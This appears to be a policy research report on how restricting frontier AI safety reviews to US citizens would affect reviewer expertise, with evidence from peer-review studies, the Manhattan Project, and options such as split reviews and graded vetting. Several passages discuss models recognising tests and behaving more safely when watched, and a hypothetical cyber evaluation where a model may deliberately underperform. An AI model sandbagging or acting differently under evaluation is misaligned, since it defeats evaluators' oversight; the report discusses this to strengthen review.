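*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at a US medical school. The team randomly assigned 15 of 150 research proposals to each of 142 leading researchers from inside and outside the field of endocrine-related disease. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

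Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant reviewers. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that experts noticed more problems. Their results did not fit the idea that experts were protecting their own interests, or that less expert reviewers' scores were just more random.

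The choice of reviewers also changed which proposals looked best. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved by almost 32 places from its rank under all 15 reviewers. They doubt that averaging many less expert people's opinions can make up for what those people miss.

This result seems to apply fairly well to safety review, where the main job is to find problems the developer missed. If an agency replaces a foreign specialist with an American from a neighbouring field, the American may well be too generous to the developer, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a worse review from an American with the same specialty.

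However, nobody knew the true quality of the proposals, so the experts may have been too harsh rather than more accurate. Reviewers also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, and the researchers suspect that the reviewers misjudged unfamiliar ideas. Misjudging new ideas could also be a problem in AI safety, where a developer may rely on a method only a few months old.

Some evidence suggests that expertise matters less. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) examines reviews of proposals to use ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile. Reviews from people with little knowledge of a topic got about the same quality ratings as reviews from people in the field, and students and postdocs got about the same ratings as senior researchers.

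But the ALMA ratings measure how good a review seemed, not whether it was right. A clear, friendly review can get a high rating even if it misses a fatal flaw. The ALMA result is a reason not to assume that only famous specialists can write useful reviews, but it is weak evidence about who would notice that a model was hiding an ability.

#### Expertise and bias

People who know a subject best often have a stake in it. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied this problem at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the US. Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes data on almost 100,000 grant applications and the committees that judged them. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

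Better applicants probably get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members had similar scientific qualifications to temporary ones but more influence. Li measured quality by later publications and citations, including those for projects that the NIH had turned down.

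In the draft, each additional permanent committee member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Some of this was bias, but the committees were also better at recognising good work among these applicants. Li estimated that treating these applicants like those with no close reviewer would lower the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%.

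The published version concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at about 3%.

Li's finding is more relevant to conflict-of-interest rules than to citizenship rules. Excluding a developer's former employees removes some bias along with their expertise. A review that excludes non-citizens also loses expertise, but the remaining reviewers are no less biased towards the developer, so the benefit has to come from better security.

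A smaller pool might also tempt an agency to relax its conflict-of-interest rules, because those rules exclude more people than the citizenship requirement does. Relaxing them could be worse than accepting a slightly less skilled team. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Enron, the energy company whose outside auditors failed to uncover its fraud partly because they were not independent of its managers.

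The 3% figure does not measure how many dangerous models would pass a safety review. The NIH chooses among thousands of projects, so a few bad choices make little difference to the average, whereas a safety team may have only one chance to notice a serious problem.

#### How much depends on who happens to review

In 2021 NeurIPS gave 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

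More recent conferences have probably been about as inconsistent. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR, another major machine learning conference, to simulate a second committee for papers from 2017 to 2025. The estimated disagreement rate was 20% to 25%, with no clear trend. This method is less reliable than a real experiment, and with four reviewers per paper it gave less disagreement than NeurIPS had found.

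These results suggest that which reviewers a paper happens to get can matter more than a modest difference in reviewers' average skill. But accepting a paper is partly a matter of taste, since two good reviewers can agree on what it shows and disagree on how interesting it is. Reviewers should agree more often on whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack, though they may disagree just as much on whether the developer's evidence is good enough to justify releasing the model.

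The NeurIPS ethics checks are a closer match to safety review, because both involve looking for problems. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers as possible ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to uncertainty about what reviewers should flag.

The small overlap may mean that each committee missed most of the problems. Biologists estimate animal populations by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. A similar calculation here gives roughly 170 papers with problems (23 × 22 / 3), although the two committees together flagged only 42. The estimate could be far off because the overlap is only three papers, and it assumes that every flag was correct and every problem equally easy to notice. Even so, a second team might have found many problems that the first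 one missed.

The second committees also caught some serious errors. Four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected because of what the organisers considered a "fatal flaw". This suggests that a citizens-only rule for an AI review could do more harm by leaving too few people for a second, independent team than by making the first team slightly less skilled. There may be enough citizens for both teams in general evaluation work, but there may not be in a specialty with eight citizens, most of whom have other jobs.

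### Who is on existing review teams

None of the three best-known organisations that review frontier models appears to publish how many of its staff are US citizens. Staff members' names and universities are a poor guide to citizenship, but office locations and hiring rules give some indication.

| Organisation | Public information about staff | Who a US citizens-only rule would probably exclude |
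| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | 25 people listed as technical staff | About 4 to 12 of them, if they resemble frontier lab researchers |
| Apollo Research | About 35 people in London and Europe and three in San Francisco in spring 2026 | Most of the team |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical jobs open to almost all nationalities | Nearly everyone |

METR is based in the US but is open to hiring noncitizens. In an advertisement for an engineer, METR (2026) offered to help with a work visa and expected the H-1B to be exempt from the annual cap. The range in the table assumes that METR has the same share of noncitizens as the earlier estimate for researchers at frontier labs, 15% to 50%. METR could probably still staff a review with the remaining 13 to 21 people, though it might lose its only expert on a particular method.

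Apollo Research would be in a much worse position. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports three people in the San Francisco office and a goal of more than ten by the end of the year. A job advertisement from around the same time puts the company's team in London and Europe at about 35. Most of those 35 are presumably not US citizens, and the three people in San Francisco may not all be citizens either, since the company offers visas and transfers between offices.

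A rule limiting review to US citizens would exclude nearly all of the UK institute's staff. The institute's own nationality limits depend on the job. According to AISI's *Careers* page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Not every role requires security vetting, and the lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK.

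The British rules are stricter for the most sensitive work. An AISI job on chemical and biological risks requires Developed Vetting, the top clearance level, which the *Research Scientist* advertisement describes as "largely restricted to UK nationals". Britain seems to consider nationality limits worthwhile for some AI safety research, but not all of it.

A US citizens-only rule would have excluded most or nearly all of the teams at Apollo Research and the UK institute that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. It would have done less damage to METR's work, such as its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Public information doesn't show which findings would have been lost, because the organisations don't publish who found what.

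### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of a secret American project that depended on foreign-born scientists. The government admitted them case by case. They did some of the project's most important work and were also the source of one of its worst leaks.

Enrico Fermi is the strongest example of an expert whom a citizens-only rule would have excluded. He came to the US from Italy in early 1939 and became a US citizen in July 1944, so he was still an Italian citizen in December 1942, when he led the team in Chicago that started the first nuclear reactor. In 1940, Army intelligence had recommended against letting Fermi or Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, do secret work. It described Szilard as very pro-German, although he was a Jewish refugee.

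A citizens-only rule would not have excluded Hans Bethe, who is often mentioned alongside Fermi. He was born in Germany and became a US citizen in 1941, two years before he took charge of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

Bethe also did something close to a safety review. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, another recently naturalized physicist, worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe checked Teller's calculation and found that some of its assumptions were wrong and that the disaster was extremely unlikely. Few people in the world could have answered the question, and the evidence was secret.

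Today's background check might have been a bigger obstacle for both men than citizenship. Bethe's father lived in Germany during the war, and Teller's parents lived in Hungary, which was on Germany's side. Under the current guideline on foreign influence, each man would have faced a very heavy burden to show that these ties were not a security risk. A modern agency that copied the wartime citizenship rule but not the willingness to make exceptions might have lost both men.

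The German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, by contrast, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. He became a British citizen in 1942, came to the US with a group of British scientists in late 1943, and later worked in Bethe's division at Los Alamos. The Americans relied on British assurances about him. While at Los Alamos, he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its own bomb.

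A US citizens-only rule would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, though he could still have passed the Soviet Union what he knew from British research. It would not have kept out Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were both born in New York and also spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos.

The Manhattan Project was probably better off with foreign scientists than without them, but one case can't show that including them generally helps. Fermi was among the best physicists in the world, and most candidates for an AI review team would be easier to replace. Many of the refugees also had strong personal reasons to want Germany to lose. An AI researcher from China may like living in California but have no comparable reason to oppose the Chinese government.

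The project also needed people to invent things for years, while a reviewer may work for only a few weeks. Excluding noncitizens from review therefore does less harm in most cases, because an agency can often find another good reviewer. But a few weeks is also enough time for a spy to steal secrets if the evidence includes something like a method for breaking a widely used cipher.

### Full access or better reviewers?

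A citizens-only rule could improve a review if it let the team see much more. Secrecy caused a safety problem during the Manhattan Project. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making. Emilio Segrè, an Italian-born physicist, visited the plant and saw that workers were storing uranium in ways that could start a chain reaction. The army then let Feynman explain enough of the physics for the staff to work safely.

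The earlier model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose an open team of five would notice a serious flaw 80% of the time if it saw the relevant evidence, and that one standard deviation of skill matters as much as one of luck. If 40% of candidates are citizens, the best citizens-only team would notice the flaw about 70% of the time when drawn from the large pool and about 57% when drawn from the small specialty.

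If the citizens see everything and the open team sees only a summary, the open team does better only if the summary contains the necessary clue more than 88% of the time in the large pool, or 71% of the time in the small specialty. These numbers depend on an invented detection rate and an arbitrary value for luck, but they show why moderately better reviewers can't make up for a poor summary.

A summary may well leave out the clue reviewers need, because its writer decides what matters, and a developer that overlooked a problem is unlikely to mention it. Reviewers also need details that can look unimportant, such as whether the developer tested a version of the model with extra training for the task. Charnock and colleagues explain that access to a model's internal workings allows more effective testing than seeing only its answers. If outsiders test only the public version, its safeguards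 can also hide what the model can do.

Access is becoming more important as models get better at recognising tests. A model that knows it is being tested may behave more safely than it would in normal use. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access to deal with this problem. In September 2026, Apollo went further and called for evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as employees. It argued that testing only the final version could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in getting more access, but its argument about timing is reasonable.

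A clearance does not guarantee full access, because the need-to-know rule still applies. The developer can also refuse to share its model weights or training methods. A cleared team that reads classified test results but can only send prompts to the model may be no better informed than an uncleared team working inside the company.

Access is also of little use without expertise. Anderljung and colleagues list the two separately among their requirements for outside scrutiny. If only three people understand a method and none of them can get a clearance, a cleared team might open every file and still not recognise the problem. More files also take more time to read, and outside evaluators are often short of time.

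Reviews may also lack skills outside AI. Anderljung and colleagues point out that only a few people in government may have expertise in countering biological weapons. Many of them presumably have clearances already. A citizens-only rule might therefore do little harm to the biological part of a review but seriously weaken the part that examines whether the model deliberately underperformed.

The case for a small cleared team is strongest when the evidence is classified, a summary would leave out important details, and enough citizens have the necessary skills. Even then, an agency could use both cleared and uncleared reviewers. If the evidence is not classified, the developer can usually give foreign reviewers full access too. A citizens-only rule would then shrink the pool of reviewers without giving those who remain access to more evidence.

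## How could experts who cannot be cleared take part?

Experts who can't get a clearance could still help with a classified review by designing the tests and questioning the results, while a small cleared team reads the raw evidence. If the evidence is sensitive but not classified, a developer could show it directly to more of these experts and vet each one according to how much they would see. Speeding up citizenship would add fewer experts than these approaches and take longer.

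The share of frontier lab researchers who can't hold a clearance, and so need such a route, may be higher than the earlier estimate of 15% to 50%. ClearanceJobs reports that Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, told a conference that roughly half of the company's research team "aren't U.S. persons". Green card holders are US persons under export rules, but they can't hold clearances. If Mulligan used the term in that sense, more than half of the team can't hold a clearance.

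This is one spoken remark about one company, and Mulligan may have meant non-citizens. But if half of the 2,000 uncleared frontier experts are non-citizens, there are about 1,000 of them rather than 660. The estimates below use 660, so those that count only non-citizens may be about a third too low.

### Wider use of Limited Access Authorizations

Employers seem to avoid Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs), which let a non-citizen read specified material for one project, but agencies could make them more useful without changing the rules. An agency planning a series of cyber evaluations could ask a disclosure official to decide in advance which results it may release to Britain or Canada. It could keep intelligence reports out of the test material, since a contractor's LAA can't cover them. It could also define the project as a year of evaluations, so a reviewer wouldn't need a new authorization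 for each model.

The Defense Department could also bring some of these experts into the country. The Institute for Progress points to the H-1B2, a visa for researchers on certain cooperative defence projects. The law sets aside 100 of these visas, but the department uses only about 30% of them. The visa gives no access to classified information, but a British researcher could use it to join a project that later justifies a Limited Access Authorization (LAA).

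LAAs would add few reviewers. Of the 660 non-citizens, about 130 would be independent of the developers at the rate assumed earlier, and about 40 of those would accept both the vetting and the pay. If a quarter of the 40 come from countries with which the US readily shares Secret information, that leaves about ten. The quarter is a guess. Europeans made up about a sixth of the foreign-educated authors at US institutions in 2019, and countries such as Canada, Australia and Japan would add some more.

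The main weakness of a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) is that it does almost nothing for Chinese citizens, who are probably the largest group of foreign AI researchers in the US.

### Splitting the review

In a split review, people without clearances do all the work that doesn't require seeing secrets, and cleared people do the rest. Bucknall and colleagues describe a privacy problem in which one side needs what the other wants to keep private, which suggests how to divide the work.

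An expert can do a task without a clearance if it requires none of the information an agency must keep secret. For example, an uncleared expert could choose how many attempts a model gets at each problem, but couldn't read the transcript of an attack on a classified target.

#### A cyberattack evaluation

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model can break into the kind of network that controls a power station. It has 40 classified tasks based on real weaknesses in such networks. The work could be divided like this:

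| Part of the evaluation | Cleared team | Uncleared experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test method and scoring rules | Follows them | Write them |
| 40 practice tasks based on public weaknesses | Runs them | Write them |
| 40 classified tasks | Writes and runs them | Do not see them |
| Transcripts of the classified runs | Reads them | Do not see them |
| Scores, settings and the stage at which each attempt failed | Gets them approved for release | Check and question them |
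| The model's internal workings during the practice tasks | Uses the findings | Study them at the developer's office |

The uncleared experts first set the conditions of the test. They ask for a version of the model without its safety training and insist on an identifier for the exact version. Bucknall and colleagues warn that without the identifier, a developer could submit one version for testing and release another. They suggest using an arbitrary code that reveals nothing about the model's design.

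The cleared team then runs both sets of tasks. The model solves 28 of the 40 practice tasks (70%) but 12 of the 40 classified ones (30%). This gap of 40 percentage points has a standard error of about ten points, so chance alone would very rarely produce it.

There are several possible explanations. The classified tasks may be harder. The model may have seen similar practice tasks during training, which would inflate its practice score. It may have recognised that the classified tasks were a serious test and deliberately done badly. Or the setup may have been faulty.

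The uncleared experts ask at which step the model failed. The cleared team reports that in 18 of the 28 failed classified tasks, the model stopped when it tried to download a standard tool. An experienced evaluator would probably suspect the network, because classified networks are cut off from the internet. When the cleared team installs the tools in advance and repeats the test, the model solves 24 tasks (60%). The first result would have badly understated the danger, and the experts found the mistake without learning anything about the targets.

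If a gap remained, interpretability researchers could look for signs of deliberate underperformance on the practice tasks and give their method to the cleared team. Applying the method would still take skill, but probably less than inventing it, so the cleared team might need only one or two people with frontier expertise.

#### How much it would help

Many more people could take part this way. About 400 of the 2,000 uncleared experts are independent under the earlier assumptions, and about 240 of those would accept the pay. About 48 of the 240 could get a clearance within a year. The other 190 or so, including non-citizens and Americans who don't want to be vetted, could all work on the uncleared side.

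A split review should also catch more problems than a cleared team alone. In the earlier example of a small specialty, the citizens-only team noticed a serious flaw about 57% of the time, and the open team would have noticed it 80% of the time if it had seen the evidence. If the released results contain the necessary clue half the time, the open team's chance falls to 40%. At least one team would then notice the flaw about 74% of the time, assuming the two teams make independent mistakes. The real gain would be smaller, because experts with similar training tend to miss the same things.

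There seems to be no public example of a formal split review of an AI model. The closest sign of one is OpenAI's job advertisement for a *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, who would have a Top Secret clearance, deal with the government, and work with the technical leads who design and interpret cyber evaluations. The advertisement doesn't state whether the technical leads also need clearances.

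The biggest weakness is that the agency controls what the uncleared experts learn. An official has to approve each release, which takes time, and answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. The agency might also refuse a question because the answer would embarrass it. Letting the uncleared experts publish a list of unanswered questions would discourage this, provided the questions reveal nothing secret. Someone on the cleared team also has to notice the important clue, which may be one odd sentence in a transcript.

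Export rules can still limit what uncleared experts do. Just Security points out that a cyber or weapons evaluation may release controlled information to whoever runs it. It suggests that labs may have to keep Chinese nationals away from work meant to draw out weapons-related answers, though not from the models in general. A Chinese researcher might help design the scoring rules but not run some of the practice attacks.

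### Vetting graded by access

A developer could use a technology control plan to manage foreign employees' access to unclassified evidence, as companies in other industries have long done. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

An AI developer would need to adapt the usual plan, because a model can generate controlled information that isn't in any file. Just Security therefore recommends logging what people ask a model and what it answers, as well as matching the depth of vetting to a person's access:

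- Most employees need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or who run weapons or cyber evaluations, need a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards need something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks.

The vetting described in Just Security is meant for employees, but a developer could apply it to outside reviewers. Most of them would need the review of foreign contacts. An interpretability researcher who works directly with a model's weights might need the strictest checks.

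#### The "substantive contacts" test

Section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for defence technology, offers a model for the review of foreign contacts. Under it, nationality alone doesn't bar an employee. One way to comply is to screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, or business and financial ties.

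The exemption is for foreign organisations that already have US approval to hold the technology. An American lab could copy the test, but passing it would not replace an export licence.

The test is fairer than a ban based on citizenship, but it may help fewer people than it seems to. A Chinese citizen who left China as a child and has no ties there could pass, but weekly calls to a parent in Beijing would, on a literal reading, count as continuing contact with a Chinese national. A lab writing its own rules could treat family calls more leniently than business ties, since its evidence is less sensitive than most classified material.

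#### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers, has written a more detailed plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could withstand the most capable state attackers. The standard is meant to defend against an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

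Their draft gives every position one of five "sensitivity levels". Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", which imitates the government's clearance questionnaire but relies on sources a company can lawfully use. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

The obligations grow with access too. People at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

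The standard lets anyone below the fifth level enter the most secure areas with a constant escort from someone at that level, and the company logs everything the visitor does. An outside reviewer could work this way for a week without the full vetting. But the escort would presumably be one of the developer's employees, which could make it awkward for the reviewer to pursue a suspicion about the developer.

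In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues say they have not settled how to provide equivalent screening for non-US citizens and foreign offices, which is the most important question for foreign reviewers. They also doubt that private vetting can be good enough against such strong attackers, and say companies may need the government's help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also warns in its 2026 edition that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk and that foreign agents are difficult to catch.

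#### Who should do the vetting?

A developer that vets its own reviewers could use a security concern as an excuse to reject a critic. An independent body would be a better judge, and the government has information that no company can get. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government could do selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. They propose this for developers' staff, but it would suit outside reviewers at least as well.

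It could also reduce the problem with California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which lets candidates request a copy of their background report, because the sensitive details could stay with the government. The Act also requires a written description of the inquiry and the candidate's written consent. Just Security suggests that Congress could override the relevant parts of such laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

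The law may apply differently to an outside reviewer, who isn't applying for a job with the developer. But an evaluation organisation in California that investigates its own staff would have the same problem as a lab. Thiergart and colleagues add that privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor people after vetting them.

Graded vetting could give deeper access to about 40 independent non-citizens in the US, minus any who fail, and to people at foreign organisations such as Apollo Research. Many of them can already review models under ordinary contracts, so the main gain would be that developers would be willing to show them more. The vetting would not let any of them read classified evidence. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and deter the best people.

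### Faster citizenship

OpenAI's Mulligan has called for an accelerated path to citizenship for foreign researchers. US law already has a narrow one. Section 316(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act allows applicants to naturalize after one year of residence if they have made an "extraordinary contribution" to national security or to intelligence work. The intelligence, justice and immigration authorities must all agree, and no more than five people a year can use the provision.

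Five places a year would make little difference even if AI researchers got all of them. The provision also rewards a contribution someone has already made. A researcher who discovered a serious weakness in a widely used cipher might qualify, but one who would merely be a useful reviewer probably wouldn't. For the provision to make much difference, Congress would have to raise the cap and broaden the test.

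The armed forces have tried a faster path to citizenship on a much larger scale. In 2009 they began a program called Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest (MAVNI), which the army used most. It recruited non-citizens who were legally in the US and had medical training or spoke languages the military needed. Recruits didn't need a green card, and many became citizens within months of starting basic training. More than 10,000 people had joined by 2016.

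That year the Defense Department stopped taking new recruits into the program and ordered much deeper checks on those still waiting to serve, including a full background investigation and a counterintelligence review. Thousands waited, some for years, and some lost their legal immigration status in the meantime. The program shows that the government can naturalize people with scarce skills quickly if it wants to, but that security screening can bring back the delay that faster citizenship was meant to remove.

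An AI version could avoid some of this by starting the clearance investigation while the citizenship application is still pending. It would be most useful for people from India or Europe, since those with parents in China would probably still fail the background check. Under the earlier assumptions, making every non-citizen a citizen would add at most about 23 reviewers, and the true number would be lower because of those failed checks.

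The political prospects look poor. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) argues that the administration has not made foreign-born AI researchers a priority. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios largely avoided a question about recruiting the world's best AI talent.

Shortening the wait for a green card may be easier, since the executive branch could do some of it alone. The Institute for Progress says that more than 300,000 green cards authorised by Congress went unused, and that the government could make them available again. It also wants AI jobs added to "Schedule A", a list of shortage occupations whose applicants skip much of the paperwork. But neither change would produce many new experts who can be cleared before the early 2030s, because green card holders would still have to wait for citizenship.

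### Sponsoring clearances in advance

The government could also start clearing citizens with the expertise before it needs them. This would not help anyone who can't be cleared, but a split review also needs a cleared team. A Top Secret clearance takes months, while a pre-release review may last only days.

The rules don't let a contractor request clearances just to build a pool of cleared staff, so an agency would need real work for the experts from the start. For example, it could appoint 20 professors and non-profit researchers as part-time consultants who check its classified AI evaluations every three months. They would then already have clearances and know the material when an urgent case came up.

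JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government on defence and other technical questions since 1960. Many of its members hold clearances, and they do much of their work in the summer, so they can keep their university jobs. The same arrangement might suit AI researchers who would never take a full-time government post.

Developers are already helping their own employees get clearances. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that makes sure staff have the clearances and government approvals they need for classified programs. If nobody does the same for outside auditors, they may have no cleared experts who can challenge a developer's explanation of a classified result.

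Small organisations would need help with the cost of facility clearances, which require trained security officers, compliance systems and written policies. A non-profit with 25 technical staff would find these much harder to provide than OpenAI would. Gekker and colleagues want the government to support AI companies in getting the clearances.

Under the earlier assumptions, a year of advance sponsorship would produce about 48 cleared reviewers, and 68 once the slower cases finished. Some would lose touch with frontier research while they waited for work, so the agency would have to keep recruiting. Academics may also dislike the secrecy obligations, which continue after the work ends and can require them to submit later writing for government review.

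### The British alternative

Britain lets some foreign citizens read classified material. Its middle level of vetting, the Security Check, allows regular access to Secret material and occasional supervised access to Top Secret. Officials look at applicants' criminal, financial and MI5 records, and at their foreign travel and contacts. The result depends largely on whether the applicant has lived in Britain long enough for officials to check their past. A researcher who is an Indian citizen may pass after several years in London, but can't hold any US clearance, even while living in the United States.

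Nationality still matters for the most sensitive work. Officials can attach conditions to a clearance that bar the holder from certain material, and they can mark documents for British citizens only.

The UK AI Security Institute uses both approaches. It requires two years of residence for the lower levels of vetting, while work on chemical and biological risks requires Developed Vetting, which is largely limited to British citizens. Foreign researchers can therefore do much of the institute's work, but probably not the most sensitive parts.

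In principle, the US could adopt a residence rule for Secret AI evaluations without Congress, because the citizenship requirement comes from an executive order. The rule would help researchers who have lived in the US for years but are still waiting for a green card, though those with close family in China would benefit only if officials also relaxed the guideline on foreign influence.

Congress could pass a confidentiality law that punishes reviewers of any nationality for disclosing a developer's unclassified evidence. The US and its allies could also agree to recognise one another's clearances for joint AI evaluations, which would spare British or Canadian experts a second investigation.

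### The options compared

The numbers below are rough estimates for reviewers who don't work for a developer. They can't be added together, because the same person may appear in several rows.

| Option | Speed | Experts added | Security cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wider use of LAAs | Often more than a year per person | About 10, mostly from close allies | Low to moderate, since access is supervised and stops at Secret |
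| Split review | Weeks to months, once a cleared team exists | Up to 190, who never see the raw evidence | Low, if officials check every release carefully |
| Graded vetting | Months | About 40 in the US and more abroad, for unclassified evidence only | Moderate, since private checks can miss a skilled agent |
| Faster citizenship | Years, and a new law for more than a few people | At most about 23 | Low, since each person still needs a clearance |
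| Advance sponsorship | Six months to a year for most people | About 48 in the first year, all of them already citizens | Low, though more people would know the secrets |
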